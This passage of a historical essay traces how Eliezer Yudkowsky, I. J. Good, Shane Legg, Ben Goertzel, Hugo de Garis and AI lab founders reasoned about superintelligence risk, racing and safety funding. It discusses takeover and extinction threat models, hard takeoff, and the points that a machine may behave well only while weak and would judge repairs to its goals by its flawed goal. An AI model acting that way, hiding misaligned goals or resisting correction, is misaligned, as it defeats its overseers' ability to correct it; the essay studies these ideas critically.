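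Another member of the list wanted to create superintelligence by gradually uploading and augmenting humans. Yudkowsky replied that this was "too damn slow". He said enhancement would take at least a decade and would really have to start in infancy, and that he couldn't rely on the world lasting that long.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had assumed, until about 2001, that AI could not be dangerous. But he had already considered a danger in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), an email he sent to the list on 7 September 1998. He was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for atoms. He was willing to accept "a painful death" for himself, those he loved and all of humanity. He reasoned that every earlier generation had died, and that it might not be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to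 something greater. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity would hardly change as the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%.

Yudkowsky had seen that a superintelligence might kill everyone. He did not treat this as a reason to stop, because he thought an ethical superintelligence would do so only if it was morally right. Better forecasts could not have changed his mind while he believed that, because he first had to change his view of what would make the outcome bad.

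In March 1999, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that he did not want superhumans to wipe him out. Yudkowsky replied that he was content to let them make their own judgements but would not help them, and that he would "actively oppose ANY attempt to wipe out humanity". He added that anything intelligent enough to do it without risking a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite his opposition. This reply fits badly with how resigned he had sounded six months earlier, and with his later claim that he had not taken the danger seriously when he was young, but it didn't change his plans.

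### The race against nanotechnology

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky announced a plan to reach the Singularity by 2010 (*SITE*, 2000). In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he said that 2005 would be better. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, companies would build an industry on it because it made software cheaper to produce, and a nonprofit institute would use the results to develop a seed AI. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the project alive for three years.

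Yudkowsky guessed that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 or earlier, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He expected the world to end in a nanotechnological war unless somebody changed its course. He thought money and talent could speed up AI, but that uploading was too far behind to catch up. He wrote of the kind of Singularity people would get, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." He defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity for good. He allowed that billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure, but a machine that killed everyone and went on thinking would not meet his definition of a complete one.

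A numerical example helps show what must be true for the race argument to hold. Yudkowsky used a 30% chance of nanotechnological war in a worked example in the plan; the other figures here are invented. Suppose a rushed AI arrives before nanotechnology and prevents the war, leaving the AI itself as the only danger. A careful AI takes longer to build, so people must first survive the 30% risk of war.

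| Chance that a rushed AI kills everyone | Chance that a careful AI kills everyone | Total risk if people rush | Total risk if people take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 33.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 37% |
| 95% | 50% | 95% | 65% |

If AI is harmless, taking more care adds thirty percentage points of risk with no benefit, so the choice requires no knowledge of AI safety. Once AI carries its own risk, the choice depends on how much the extra years would reduce that risk, as in Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. Rushing can still be better, as it is when the risk from AI is 20%, but someone has to estimate the reduction. Yudkowsky had no reason to do so, because he did not consider extermination by ethical machines a loss. He was also wrong about the deadline, since nobody had built assemblers by 2010.

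In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained why he would not try to delay nanotechnology instead of speeding up AI. He argued that if each technologist tried to suppress whatever he thought most dangerous, they would all be too busy sabotaging one another to get anywhere. A law against nanotechnology would lead to laws against AI, and rogue states would ignore both. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He thought that someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also objected that people would die of old age during any delay, and he wanted his four grandparents, who were all still alive, to survive.

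### People who would rather not die

Yudkowsky at first believed that a superintelligence would do whatever was right, so nobody had any reason to fight over who built it. When a list member wanted a spacecraft to escape in, he replied in March 1999 that "We're all in this together". He recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) that he came to doubt this view in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless.

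By his own theory he could ignore them, since respecting their wishes wouldn't be right in a world where nothing was right. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them. The resulting conflict in the present could do harm if life turned out to have a meaning after all. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would probably rather not die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should actually be doing what he thinks he is doing. So he began to work out what morality to give an AI as a fallback, in case it did not find one for itself.

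Programming a machine to do "what is right" requires specifying what each part of the program does, so Yudkowsky had to think about morality in much more detail than before, though he had expected only to fix a minor problem. He later thought this practice mattered far more than his odd reason for starting.

In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical work that described the design features an AI would need to be benevolent and analysed how its psychology would differ from a human's. "Friendly AI" was his term for an AI designed so that its goals remain good for humanity. He asked whether a new mind would be helpful, hostile or indifferent. Few enthusiasts in the 1990s had paid much attention to the last possibility, even though an AI could be indifferent to people without being malicious or mistaken about ethics.

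Yudkowsky was slow to give up his belief that a superintelligence would be ethical. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, though Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He still wanted the Singularity as fast as possible. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he explained that he had considered Friendly AI a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having this fallback made it easier to admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, and then 20%, without feeling that the world was lost. But because no single admission was large, he could repair his arguments each time and carry on. The institute still meant to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

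The same essay implies that Friendly AI led him to drop at least the open-source project of 1999. He did drop it, but in a note he added to the plan after the institute opened, he attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might let a private team build one with fewer resources. That is a reason to expect success sooner, and has little to do with safety.

### "I'm not ready"

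In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He thought of evolution and intelligence as opposites because only intelligence can look ahead. When a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether his ideas for AI were too close to the human mind, Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for people to design.

Yudkowsky credits a science-fiction story with changing his mind. He was trying to write about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome by constraining the events that lead up to it. The effect involves neither thought nor evolution, so it gave him a third example to compare with those two. He saw that all three steer events towards a small set of possible futures, and he called anything that does this an "optimisation process".

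Yudkowsky had previously thought of intelligence as achieving goals. The word "goal" had misled him because it suggests someone who wants something and might reconsider whether it is worth wanting, which nobody expects of a physical effect. He now pictured a superintelligence as much like RatioBot, the imaginary robot that Bostrom had described to him in 1999. It would steer the future toward whatever outcome it ranked highest, even if that outcome was paperclips.

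Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably a machine searching for its purpose first gathers whatever would be useful for any purpose, and this one would have kept gathering because it would never have found a purpose.

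In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002. He decided to stop and say "I'm not ready". He wrote that this was hard because AGI researchers respect people who have code, and give some credit to people who would write code if they had funding. Someone who admits he does not know how to begin loses status with both researchers and the public. Yudkowsky also had to give up the idea that being better than his rivals was enough, since the best project in the world could still get everyone killed.

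The Singularity Institute's founders had set it up to write a seed AI, but after the decision it first had to find out how to make one safe. Yudkowsky was still interested in superintelligence, and he had not asked anyone outside the institute to stop pursuing it. On 9 December 2002, in a message that a reader quoted under the essay, he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, which in 1998 he had dismissed as too slow. But he thought the research would need at least $100 million a year, and nobody was offering that.

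Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to this strategy in the comments. He thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing whether it was a good place to be. Legg was right about the race, but his objection shows only that a careful team would probably lose, and a careless winner would be as dangerous to Legg as to everyone else.

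### What the 2008 account leaves out

Yudkowsky describes 2000 to 2002 mostly as a period of private discovery. Atkins and Gilliam play small parts, and it "occurs" to him that some people would rather an AI did not kill them. His four essays on those years never mention Bostrom, who had made the same point to him in March 1999. Perhaps Yudkowsky forgot the exchange, or perhaps he needed to reach the point himself after rejecting it from an opponent in a public argument. Either way, he had heard the idea more than a year before he acted on it, and he remembered it as newer than it was.

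Yudkowsky also told the story to show would-be AGI builders, who gave him the excuses he had once used himself, what those excuses had led to. The lesson is clearer if a foolish young Eliezer suddenly comes to his senses, but the surviving messages look more like those of a young man who half saw the danger, contradicted himself and changed his mind bit by bit.

Still, parts of his explanation are plausible and fit the documents. Arguments about whether superintelligence would be moral did little to change his plans. He changed them after he had to specify a morality in enough detail to program, and after he had a fallback that made doubt less frightening. He also had little to lose by changing them, whereas some AGI researchers, as he pointed out, had already raised venture capital and promised returns within five years. But this is one man's account of himself, and he was unusual in answering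 to no employer except an institute he had helped to found. His account can suggest what to look for in other people's histories, but we can't infer from it how common his experience was.

Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky went from one confident view to nearly the opposite one by reasoning alone. No machine in that period came close to testing whether intelligence brings morality with it. In 2008 a commenter asked how much his "gross past failures" had reduced his confidence in his current views. The question is fair, but his later view assumes less, because being careful with a superintelligence requires only doubt that it will turn out well, not the confidence that recklessness would require.

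### From building it safely to stopping everyone

For about twenty years after 2002, Yudkowsky's main answer to the danger was to figure out how to build a superintelligence that people could trust. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. He still worried, as he had in 1998, that people would write down the wrong values, but he no longer hoped that a machine would find the right ones unless its designers made it look in the right place. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on him, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook cites his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their own designs to contain flaws.

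On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to forget the word "Singularity", which he says has acquired "unsavory connotations". He also treats everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as obsolete. But he still did not advocate bans in 2016, when he told the science journalist John Horgan in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he doubted any law could delay AI for long.

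By 2022 he had lost hope that the research would succeed in time. On 1 April he wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want, and should instead try to die with a little more dignity. He left readers to decide how much of the post was an April Fools' joke. He defended the institute's work as better than nothing and regretted that the world had not put thousands of its brightest young people on the problem. He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising humanity's chances from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising them from 2% to 4%, so people who expect to fail still have a reason to work.

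Early in 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast. Just afterwards, one of the hosts said he was going to need some help dealing with it (*Full Transcript*). In a follow-up session (*Transcript*), the other participants asked Yudkowsky about a line they attributed to the institute's executive director: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track the sale of AI chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Soon afterwards he said that, from what he had heard,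 ordinary people were more willing to consider stopping than the people he had talked to before.

In 2000 Yudkowsky had hoped to reach the Singularity without attracting much public interest. He had even considered moving the project to Australia or China if American laws got in the way. He had also argued that bans only hand a technology to outlaws, an objection he needed to answer in 2023. Part of the answer is that the technology had changed. In 2000 he had imagined a seed AI project that a couple of programmers could start with $100,000, and no inspector would have found them. The leading systems of 2023 needed thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can count. A ban is therefore easier to enforce than one on his early project or on Drexler's replicators would have been, but only for as long as dangerous systems need so much hardware.

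In January 2024 the institute, which had been founded to build superintelligence, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It would aim for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, at least until people knew how to build it safely.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what such a system will end up wanting. They argue that a superintelligence made this way would want strange things and use up the world to get them. They propose a treaty that would put all large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring, and they suggest limiting unmonitored collections to as few as eight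 of the best chips of 2024. They also want to ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient, because it would let people build a dangerous system with fewer chips. In 2000, by contrast, Yudkowsky had wanted to publish his AI's code so that programmers around the world could improve it.

If they are right about the danger, the deaths that Yudkowsky once gave as a reason for hurrying are no longer a reason to hurry, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. Suppose a rushed superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of curing ageing. Rushing then saves, on average, 5% of the people now alive. Waiting saves more if researchers can make the machine safe while more than 5% of those people are still alive, which gives them most of a century.

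## Did the people building general AI change their minds?

Most of the people who set out to build general AI did not join Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling for a halt. Several agreed that it might kill everyone and kept building it. Yudkowsky came to believe that AI was dangerous, worked to make it safer, and wanted it to arrive later, but he took twenty years to reach all three positions. Others came to believe it was dangerous but did not work on safety, or worked on safety without wanting to delay AI. A few had held their views from the start.

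### Good changes one word

I. J. Good never ran an AI project, but the builders took their main argument from him. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. In it, Good quoted that sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

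Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat recounts finding it after Good's death in 2009. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and a few days later gave him a copy of the biography. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes the same passage as Barrat, but he was reviewing Barrat's book, so his article is not a second source. Gray also explains that Good expected machines to amend their own programming and slip out of control, but the passage Barrat quotes mentions only competition.

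Good had worried before the note, naming extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's thinking in between. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He also imagined machines replacing humanity without being conscious. He valued such a "zombie world" at zero, which he thought better than a society in which most people live in misery. In 1982 he suggested people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve ethics, because philosophers had failed to do so in 2,500 years. Yudkowsky reached almost the same conclusion in 1997, and also cited 2,500 years.

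Good had known about the danger for decades, but by 1998 he had become much more pessimistic about whether people would avoid it. His reason was the one Vernor Vinge had given in 1993. Good was retired, with no company or research programme that depended on the answer. He recommends nothing in the quoted passage.

### Legg was worried before he founded DeepMind

Around 2000 Shane Legg worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind, a New York start-up that had 45 people doing AGI research. Legg later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book, though Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in his paper on nanotechnology and war. In the undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked Legg about his current interests. Legg's list began with biases in financial markets and included the safety of advanced AI.

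In 2008, Legg argued against Yudkowsky that a team that insisted on solving Friendliness first would lose the race. When others disagreed in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he went further, writing that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it did not finish first, he wrote, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Another reader concluded that in that case "we're all doomed."

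Yudkowsky replied that nobody could add good behaviour to a finished AI as a separate module. In his view, research on Friendliness was AGI research that ruled out unstable designs. Two years later a reader proposed a compromise: one team would finish the safety theory while another finished the machine, and they would then combine the two. That could work only if the team building the machine had chosen a design that fitted the theory, or was willing to wait for the theory.

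Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. In June 2011 he answered a LessWrong member's questionnaire for AI researchers about risk, collected in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. Legg ranked AI as the century's top risk, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance that badly built AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He repeated his 2008 point about needing a concrete design first. He also worried that companies and governments might start an arms race if they became alarmed in secret.

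At the end of that year, Legg left his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely date. He was trying to build, within about fifteen years, what he considered the greatest danger of the century. He was already both enthusiastic and cautious when he started the company, so he had not moved from one view to the other.

Legg was unusual among AI developers in having thought about this. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had taken up the subject, said in May 2011 that the developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, paraphrased transcript).

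The public record is thinner after that. After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a LessWrong member wanted to ask Legg whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011. Legg replied that the company was not doing media. In May 2023, he and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is consistent with what Legg had said in 2011.

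### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had closer ties to the Singularity Institute than Legg did, and he has argued against its main conclusion for longer than anyone else. The institute helped fund the start of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008. He was the institute's director of research, although OpenCog was the only research he directed there. When he described his work on his blog in October 2010, readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped it would fail. One wrote that building an AGI without being completely sure of its safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

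Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, disputed the institute's "Scary Idea", which he defined as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity but saw no good argument that it probably would. He could not find the institute's case set out in one place, so he put it together from four premises.

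The argument starts from the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel thought this reasonably plausible, but wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. LessWrong members discussed that suggestion in the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One argued that a clever enough machine would cooperate with humans because cooperation has long-run benefits. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. The best answer was that trade has to beat the alternatives. Two countries trade because their only other choice is to ignore each other, but the principle doesn't cover a machine that could also turn people into something more productive.

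The next premise is that human values are so complex and fragile that a machine with roughly the right ones could soon diverge from them disastrously. Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they are probably robust. A commenter objected that he had misdescribed the worry, saying that the main difficulty is getting even roughly human values into a machine and that most programmers underestimate it. Goertzel partly agreed, since he also called human values "nebulous and fuzzy" and thought a machine would have to learn them by living with people. But a person who learns values this way starts with a human brain, and he did not show that a machine could learn them without one.

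The other two premises concern a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself so quickly that nobody can intervene. The institute's supporters thought this fairly likely, and expected it to end badly unless it began from a provably safe design. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff from an unproven design would turn out, but thought the odds would depend on features that researchers could identify by experimenting with early systems.

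Goertzel's critics compared an unproven AGI with untested software, which nearly always goes wrong in situations its programmers did not foresee. His supporters pointed out that programs can help find and fix bugs. That is true of most bugs, but a machine with a mistake in its goal would judge any proposed repair by that goal.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would have to assume some theory of physics, which scientists might later revise, and would need an exact definition of "safe", which nobody had. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and helpers for scientists, study the machines' ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over it. He ended by reversing the accusation about the Holocaust, saying that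 people were "killing my grandma" if they refused to build beneficial AGI because of speculative fears.

Goertzel was right that showing something to be possible does not show it to be likely, and LessWrong members failed to produce the single document he had asked for. One member was told to read a long list of links and replied that he had already read virtually all of them. But Goertzel's plan works only if early systems behave enough like later ones for researchers to learn from them, and a machine may behave well mainly because it is still weak. He also had more at stake than Good did. Earlier that month he had estimated that 33 people could build an AGI toddler in about five years for $25 million, and complained that he could not raise the money.

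Goertzel and the institute largely agreed about what they wanted. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) lists views the two men shared, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

### Goertzel in 2025 and 2026

Since then Goertzel has become more hostile to the institute's approach. In 2010 he thought provably safe AGI was infeasible, and in a May 2024 post he called it "potentially a very dangerous concept". In October 2025 he answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, where he says that his response is largely the same as in 2010, but he now has a better reply about random minds. He argues that nobody is going to pick a mind at random, because developers will start with some version of human values and give the machine work that serves at least some people. Language models show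 that training can influence a machine's behaviour, and he takes this as a sign that machines can learn values. He also notes that mammals are cleverer and kinder than reptiles. However, mammals evolved to care for their young, so their kindness may come more from parenthood than from intelligence.

Goertzel may have merged several conversations in that essay. He writes that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety, while also showing off a programming language he was developing to build AGI. But Yudkowsky was himself still trying to hurry the Singularity that year. In a 2026 podcast, Goertzel says instead that Yudkowsky worried less in those days because he believed that he alone knew how to build AGI safely. That agrees better with the documents, although Goertzel mentions the request to stop in the podcast too.

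On the podcast, the host asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that sped up or slowed down everyone's AI research equally. Goertzel would speed it up, because he thinks he can get to AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government anyway, and would then get there sooner. Asked for the probability of doom, he chose "π percent", to make the point that nobody can estimate it. He called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", though he granted that it is probably true in principle. He said the important question is which combinations of intelligence and values are likely to occur in practice.

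Goertzel made another admission in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (Shapira). He has a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably remain compassionate as it rewrote itself. He has also tried to show that a nasty one would become kind, but has not convinced himself. A great deal therefore depends on who builds the first AGI. He is most afraid of the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and companies will try to use the machines against one another.

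Goertzel is still enthusiastic about AGI, though two of the conditions that once made his enthusiasm look prudent no longer hold. In 2010, he wanted researchers to learn from early systems until humanity could decide together what to do next. He now expects human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities six to twelve months later. That would make his plan much harder to carry out, because researchers would have less than a year after reaching human level. He also now says that a rational, democratic world government that would set the pace is a pleasant idea for science fiction.

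### De Garis expects a war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher and a friend of Goertzel's, spent the 1990s in Japan trying to evolve artificial brains in electronic hardware. He believed that his field would lead to the worst war in history. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that later this century people would divide over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines with trillions of times the intelligence of a human. "Cosmists" would want to build them as humanity's next step, and "Terrans" would be prepared to kill the Cosmists to prevent it. Since the weapons of the time would be far more destructive than today's, he expected billions of deaths, or "gigadeath". (Goertzel uses the word for extinction by AI, but de Garis applied it to a war that people would fight against each other before any artilect existed.)

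The Terrans in the book make a reasonable argument: nobody could guarantee that artilects would treat humans well, so the only certain protection would be never to build them. De Garis accepted this argument but still called himself a Cosmist. He thought that creating artilects would be a magnificent achievement, worth even this risk, though he also wrote that he feared for his descendants and wanted public debate to begin early. He continued his research in Belgium, the United States and China until he retired in 2010.

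De Garis shows that a person can be entirely convinced of the danger and still want to go ahead. Hans Moravec had not much minded the idea of machines replacing humanity, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children. De Garis did care about the deaths, but the artilects mattered more to him. Better evidence about the risk would not have changed his mind, because he already assumed the risk was enormous.

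### Why careful people wanted to be in front

Few founders of later AI companies shared de Garis's values. They mostly argued that somebody would build AGI anyway, and that it had better be somebody careful. LessWrong members had sketched this argument in the thread about Goertzel's essay. One thought that too little rigour would guarantee disaster, but that an overly rigorous project was sure to lose to a less rigorous one. Another proposed a project that would build AI but not let it improve itself until researchers had a proof of safety. He argued that if this project could stay about a year ahead of a reckless rival, it would be safer than one that built nothing until the proof was complete.

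Legg's 2008 objection leads to the same strategy. If safety research needs a concrete design, and the first team to build AGI will shape what follows, a worried researcher has two reasons to join the race. DeepMind's founders also tried to keep some control over how their technology would be used if they succeeded. When they sold the company to Google, they reportedly asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses.

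Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about starting an AI project. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public only years later, when Musk sued, so Altman did not write it to persuade the public.

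Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit. Altman and Musk said that spreading AI widely would protect people from anyone who tried to use it to dominate them, much as Max More and Anders Sandberg had trusted a balance among many new minds. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI. OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing and help if a careful project with good values came close to AGI first.

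In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They gave a somewhat different reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Some safety problems might appear only in models close to human level, so researchers who studied smaller ones could miss them. Large models are very expensive, and a company with products can pay for them more easily than a charity can. The founders also hoped that a leading AI company would influence industry practices and government regulation.

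### Did they speed up the race?

The most serious objection is that these founders helped create the competition they feared. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build similar models more carefully. There was one well-funded AGI company in 2014 and at least three by 2021, all founded by people who were worried about AGI. Even the Singularity Institute contributed, because Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, through its 2010 summit. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, but the connections he described are real.

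The founders have to assume that their company's extra care will reduce the risk more than the added competition increases it. Suppose a careless company working alone has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and a careful newcomer would have a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 30%. But competition also leaves both companies less time for safety research. If that raises each company's risk by more than ten percentage points, the newcomer has made things worse, even though it is the more careful of the two. It will also make things worse if it gives up much of its care to keep pace.

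The founders reply that their absence would have changed little, since computers were getting cheaper, Google and other large companies were already investing, and governments would have noticed eventually. It is plausible that their absence would not have delayed general AI by decades, but it may well have delayed it by a few years, which could matter a great deal if safety research was progressing in the meantime. The founders can also point to research from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, showed how to train an AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. This was a practical step towards getting machines to do what people want, but it also helped make language models pleasant enough to sell, so this safety work probably sped up the industry.

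Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's founders had predicted that one company's restraint would not stop the race, and they can cite this episode as evidence. Critics can reply that Anthropic held back only until a rival moved, and that its release then added another company to the market.

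Carl Shulman saw this problem in 2008, in a comment thread where Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky. He agreed that it can be right to cut back on some precautions to beat someone more reckless, but warned that the argument goes wrong when people use it "in a biased fashion". Founders have an incentive to overrate their own care and underrate their rivals', and they can't all be the most careful. The argument also applies only to a company that continues because others would, so it is no reason to oppose a limit that binds every company. In 2026, several laboratory leaders said they would support slowing down on those terms.

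## How did caution gain money, institutions and standing?

In 2000, hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists took the danger of superintelligence seriously, and the Singularity Institute was funded largely by one of its founders, Brian Atkins. By February 2015, when Sam Altman warned that superhuman machine intelligence might end humanity, the concern had become respectable. The physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had given similar warnings the year before, and many leading AI researchers had just signed a letter about making their systems safe.

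### The first donors

The earliest fundraisers still promised to bring the Singularity sooner. In October 2000 Yudkowsky estimated what a donation to the Extropians' institute might achieve. If the institute spent $1 million and made the Singularity happen four days sooner, it would save the 600,000 people who would have died in those days, or six people for every ten dollars. He got the same figure by giving the institute a hundredth of one percent of the credit for saving six billion lives. Another member, Samantha Atkins, objected that the Singularity might destroy billions of lives instead. Brian Atkins (2000), the Singularity Institute's director, wrote in *JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!* that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity, and that without such discussions AI researchers would do "clueless stuff" that was more likely to end badly.

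Only the first of Yudkowsky's calculations depends on how soon the Singularity arrives. Later donors relied on reasoning closer to the second, in which a small contribution to a good outcome is worth a great deal however long the Singularity takes.

The Singularity Institute could accept tax-deductible gifts from April 2001. It announced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was also starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its first rich outside backer was Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06 and then joined its board of advisers, according to Timelines. In a note published in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, said Yudkowsky's work had particularly impressed Thiel.

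Thiel's donations sustained the institute for years. In February 2011, its staff told Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Karnofsky (2011) recorded that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, while some visiting fellows got only room and board.

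Thiel funded people who worried about superintelligence before their concerns were respectable, but his donations are poor evidence of what he believed. Karnofsky later looked for any public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views and found none. He gathered from Thiel's talks that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general. Thiel also funded life extension and floating cities. When he invited other rich people to join him, Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* called some of the causes "arguably loony".

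### Optimists and worriers on one stage

Thiel, Ray Kurzweil and the institute started the Singularity Summit, which first met at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Admission was free. The audience filled more than 1,800 seats, and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list, according to an account in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*.

The organisers of the Singularity Summit at Stanford wanted disagreement. In the press release Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006), a Stanford host explained that some people work to hasten the Singularity while others think it unlikely or dangerous. Kurzweil would discuss whether it would come gradually or suddenly. Nick Bostrom would ask whether superintelligence would reduce existential risks such as nanotechnological war, so the programme still presented him as someone who hoped it would.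 Bill McKibben, who wanted people to give up these technologies, was also on the programme.

Three days before the Stanford summit, Bill Hibbard pointed out in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker was likely to argue for regulating AI. He wanted a public movement like the ones for consumer safety and the environment. He thought Yudkowsky was very clear about both the dangers and his "contempt for any regulation". Hibbard suggested inviting James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association, and Hughes did speak the next year. Worried speakers at Stanford could propose building superintelligence more carefully or, like McKibben, rejecting it, but none would ask governments to supervise it.

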